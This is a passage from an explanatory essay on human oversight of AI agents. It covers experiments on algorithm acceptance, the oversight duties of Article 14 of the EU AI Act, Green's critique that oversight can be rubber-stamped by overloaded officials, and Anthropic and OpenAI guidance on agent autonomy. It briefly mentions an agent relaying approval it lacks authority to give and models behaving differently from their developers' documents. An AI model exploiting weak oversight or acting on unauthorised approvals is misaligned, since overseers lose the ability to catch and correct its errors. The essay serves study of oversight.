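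A second study, with 816 people, varied how much participants could adjust the model's predictions. When they couldn't adjust them at all, 47% chose the model. When they could adjust them by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, 71%, 71% and 68% chose it, respectively. People seem to have wanted some control over the result, but the amount didn't seem to matter much to them. In both studies, those who could adjust the model's predictions made smaller errors, because more of them used it. In a third study, people who could adjust the predictions were also more satisfied with the process and more likely to choose an algorithm for later predictions.

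These results are good news only if the algorithm is better than the people using it, as it was here. An adjustment of 2 percentiles barely corrects a prediction that is off by 17.5, but allowing one led many more people to accept the model. A company could use the same technique to get people to accept a bad system. Maria might be happier with a travel agent that lets her move the departure by an hour, but that wouldn't help if it had booked the wrong day.

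The first study also included a group who saw each of the model's predictions before making their own and could differ from it as much as they liked. Their answers differed from the model's by 8 percentiles on average, compared with 19 for people who hadn't seen its predictions. People who are free to change a proposal may therefore still stay close to it.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will require human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These include systems for certain uses, such as screening job applicants, and AI in certain products, such as medical devices. An agent that books flights would probably not be classed as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must match the risks, the context and the system's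 autonomy. The provider may build them into the system or specify them for the organisation that uses it (the deployer) to put in place.

As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee a system must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on its output too much or automatically;
- interpret its output correctly;
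- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, at least two competent people must each confirm the identification as an extra check before anyone acts on it. The EU or a member state can waive this rule by law for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it considers the rule disproportionate.

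None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Most systems in use by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

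The article mostly requires that people be able to oversee a system, which is easier to check than whether they do it well. An inspector can see that a stop button exists but not whether a tired employee would press it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) addresses the problem of testing, and the measures of reliance described earlier would be one way to do it.

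In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier examine the difficulties of writing a psychological concept into law. The Act requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias, but whether people act on that awareness also depends on their training and workload, which the deployer controls. The experiment with warning labels on flattering chatbots suggests that awareness may not be enough.

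### Can oversight make things worse?

Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and argues that people are unable to do what these policies expect of them and that the policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable. An agency can answer complaints by pointing out that an official makes the final decision, even if that official could not realistically notice a mistake. The agency and the company that sold the algorithm can then avoid accountability for the harm it does.

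Some officials have the skill to notice mistakes but lack the time. Green notes in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

Before a government agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to show evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

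Oversight sometimes does work, as it did in three of the medical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed. This counts against a claim that oversight never works, but it supports Green's proposal to ask for evidence about each case.

A stronger reply is that approving an algorithm in advance can't correct its mistakes about particular people. Someone whose benefits an algorithm has wrongly stopped needs an official who can look at their case and restore the money. Such an official may also do better than one who reviews every decision, because the person affected can point out what is wrong. Green's proposal allows this kind of oversight if the agency can show that it works.

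Article 14 addresses part of Green's criticism, since it mentions automation bias and requires that people be able to override the system. But it does not require a provider to show by experiment that overseers catch errors, so a provider could technically comply by supplying good manuals and a stop button.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI say about autonomy

Two leading developers have published documents describing how they want their models to handle authority. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic recognises that waiting for a person can waste time on long tasks. It wants Claude to look for ways to avoid the delay, such as asking a question and continuing with other work, or making choices that are easy to reverse. It wants Claude to be more cautious before destructive actions, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay. If another AI agent relays an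 approval that it lacks the authority to give, Claude should treat this only as a report that somebody approved.

The late 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec puts more weight on agreeing limits in advance. An agent's scope should cover which intermediate goals it may pursue, which side effects are acceptable (such as spending money or disclosing data) and when it should stop to ask. The scope should also include a time or event after which the agent must stop unless an authorised user extends it. Maria's agent might be allowed to spend up to £600 on flights and a hotel in Lisbon, but have to ask before buying anything non-refundable and stop once she has left.

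Anthropic also writes that it expects to let AI systems do more on their own as its trust in their values and behaviour grows, though it regards giving them irrevocable power over important matters as a much larger step. It is hard to decide what evidence is enough to justify that trust. A thousand successful flight bookings would reveal little about how an agent behaves with access to a company's payroll. The developer also profits from agents that can do more by themselves, which is a reason for outsiders to examine the evidence too.

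These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave. The attack on Hugging Face and the other incidents of 2026 show that models can behave differently, so the documents are not evidence of what models do. Published limits at least give outsiders something to compare an agent's behaviour with.

### Who answers for a joint error

Suppose Maria's agent misreads her request and picks a flight that lands on Thursday evening. The summary it shows her gives the arrival time as "8:20", with no a.m. or p.m. Maria has 40 other trips to approve for colleagues that day, and she clicks "approve" after two seconds. She misses the meeting. The agent made the first mistake, but Maria would have caught it if the summary had been clearer or she had read it more carefully.

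A reasonable test of responsibility is who had the information, time and power to prevent the error. Maria had the power to refuse, but she had poor information from the summary and little time because of her workload. The developer could have made the summary clearer, and her employer could have given her fewer trips to approve or left the refundable ones to the agent. All three therefore bear some responsibility. Maria would bear much more of it if the summary had shown "8:20 p.m." and this had been her only approval that day.

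The agent can't pay compensation or lose its job, so holding it responsible would leave nobody to answer for the error. The simulated drone-strike task described earlier suggests that people may be inclined to hold it responsible anyway. Green worries that organisations will make the opposite mistake and blame whoever gave the final approval. Records of what the agent proposed, what the person saw and how long they had to respond would make both mistakes harder to make.

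Who should pay is also a separate question from who was at fault. Maria's company could apologise to the client and pay for the flight immediately, then work out with the developer what went wrong. Disciplining Maria would not fix the summary, which could mislead the next person who has to approve a flight.
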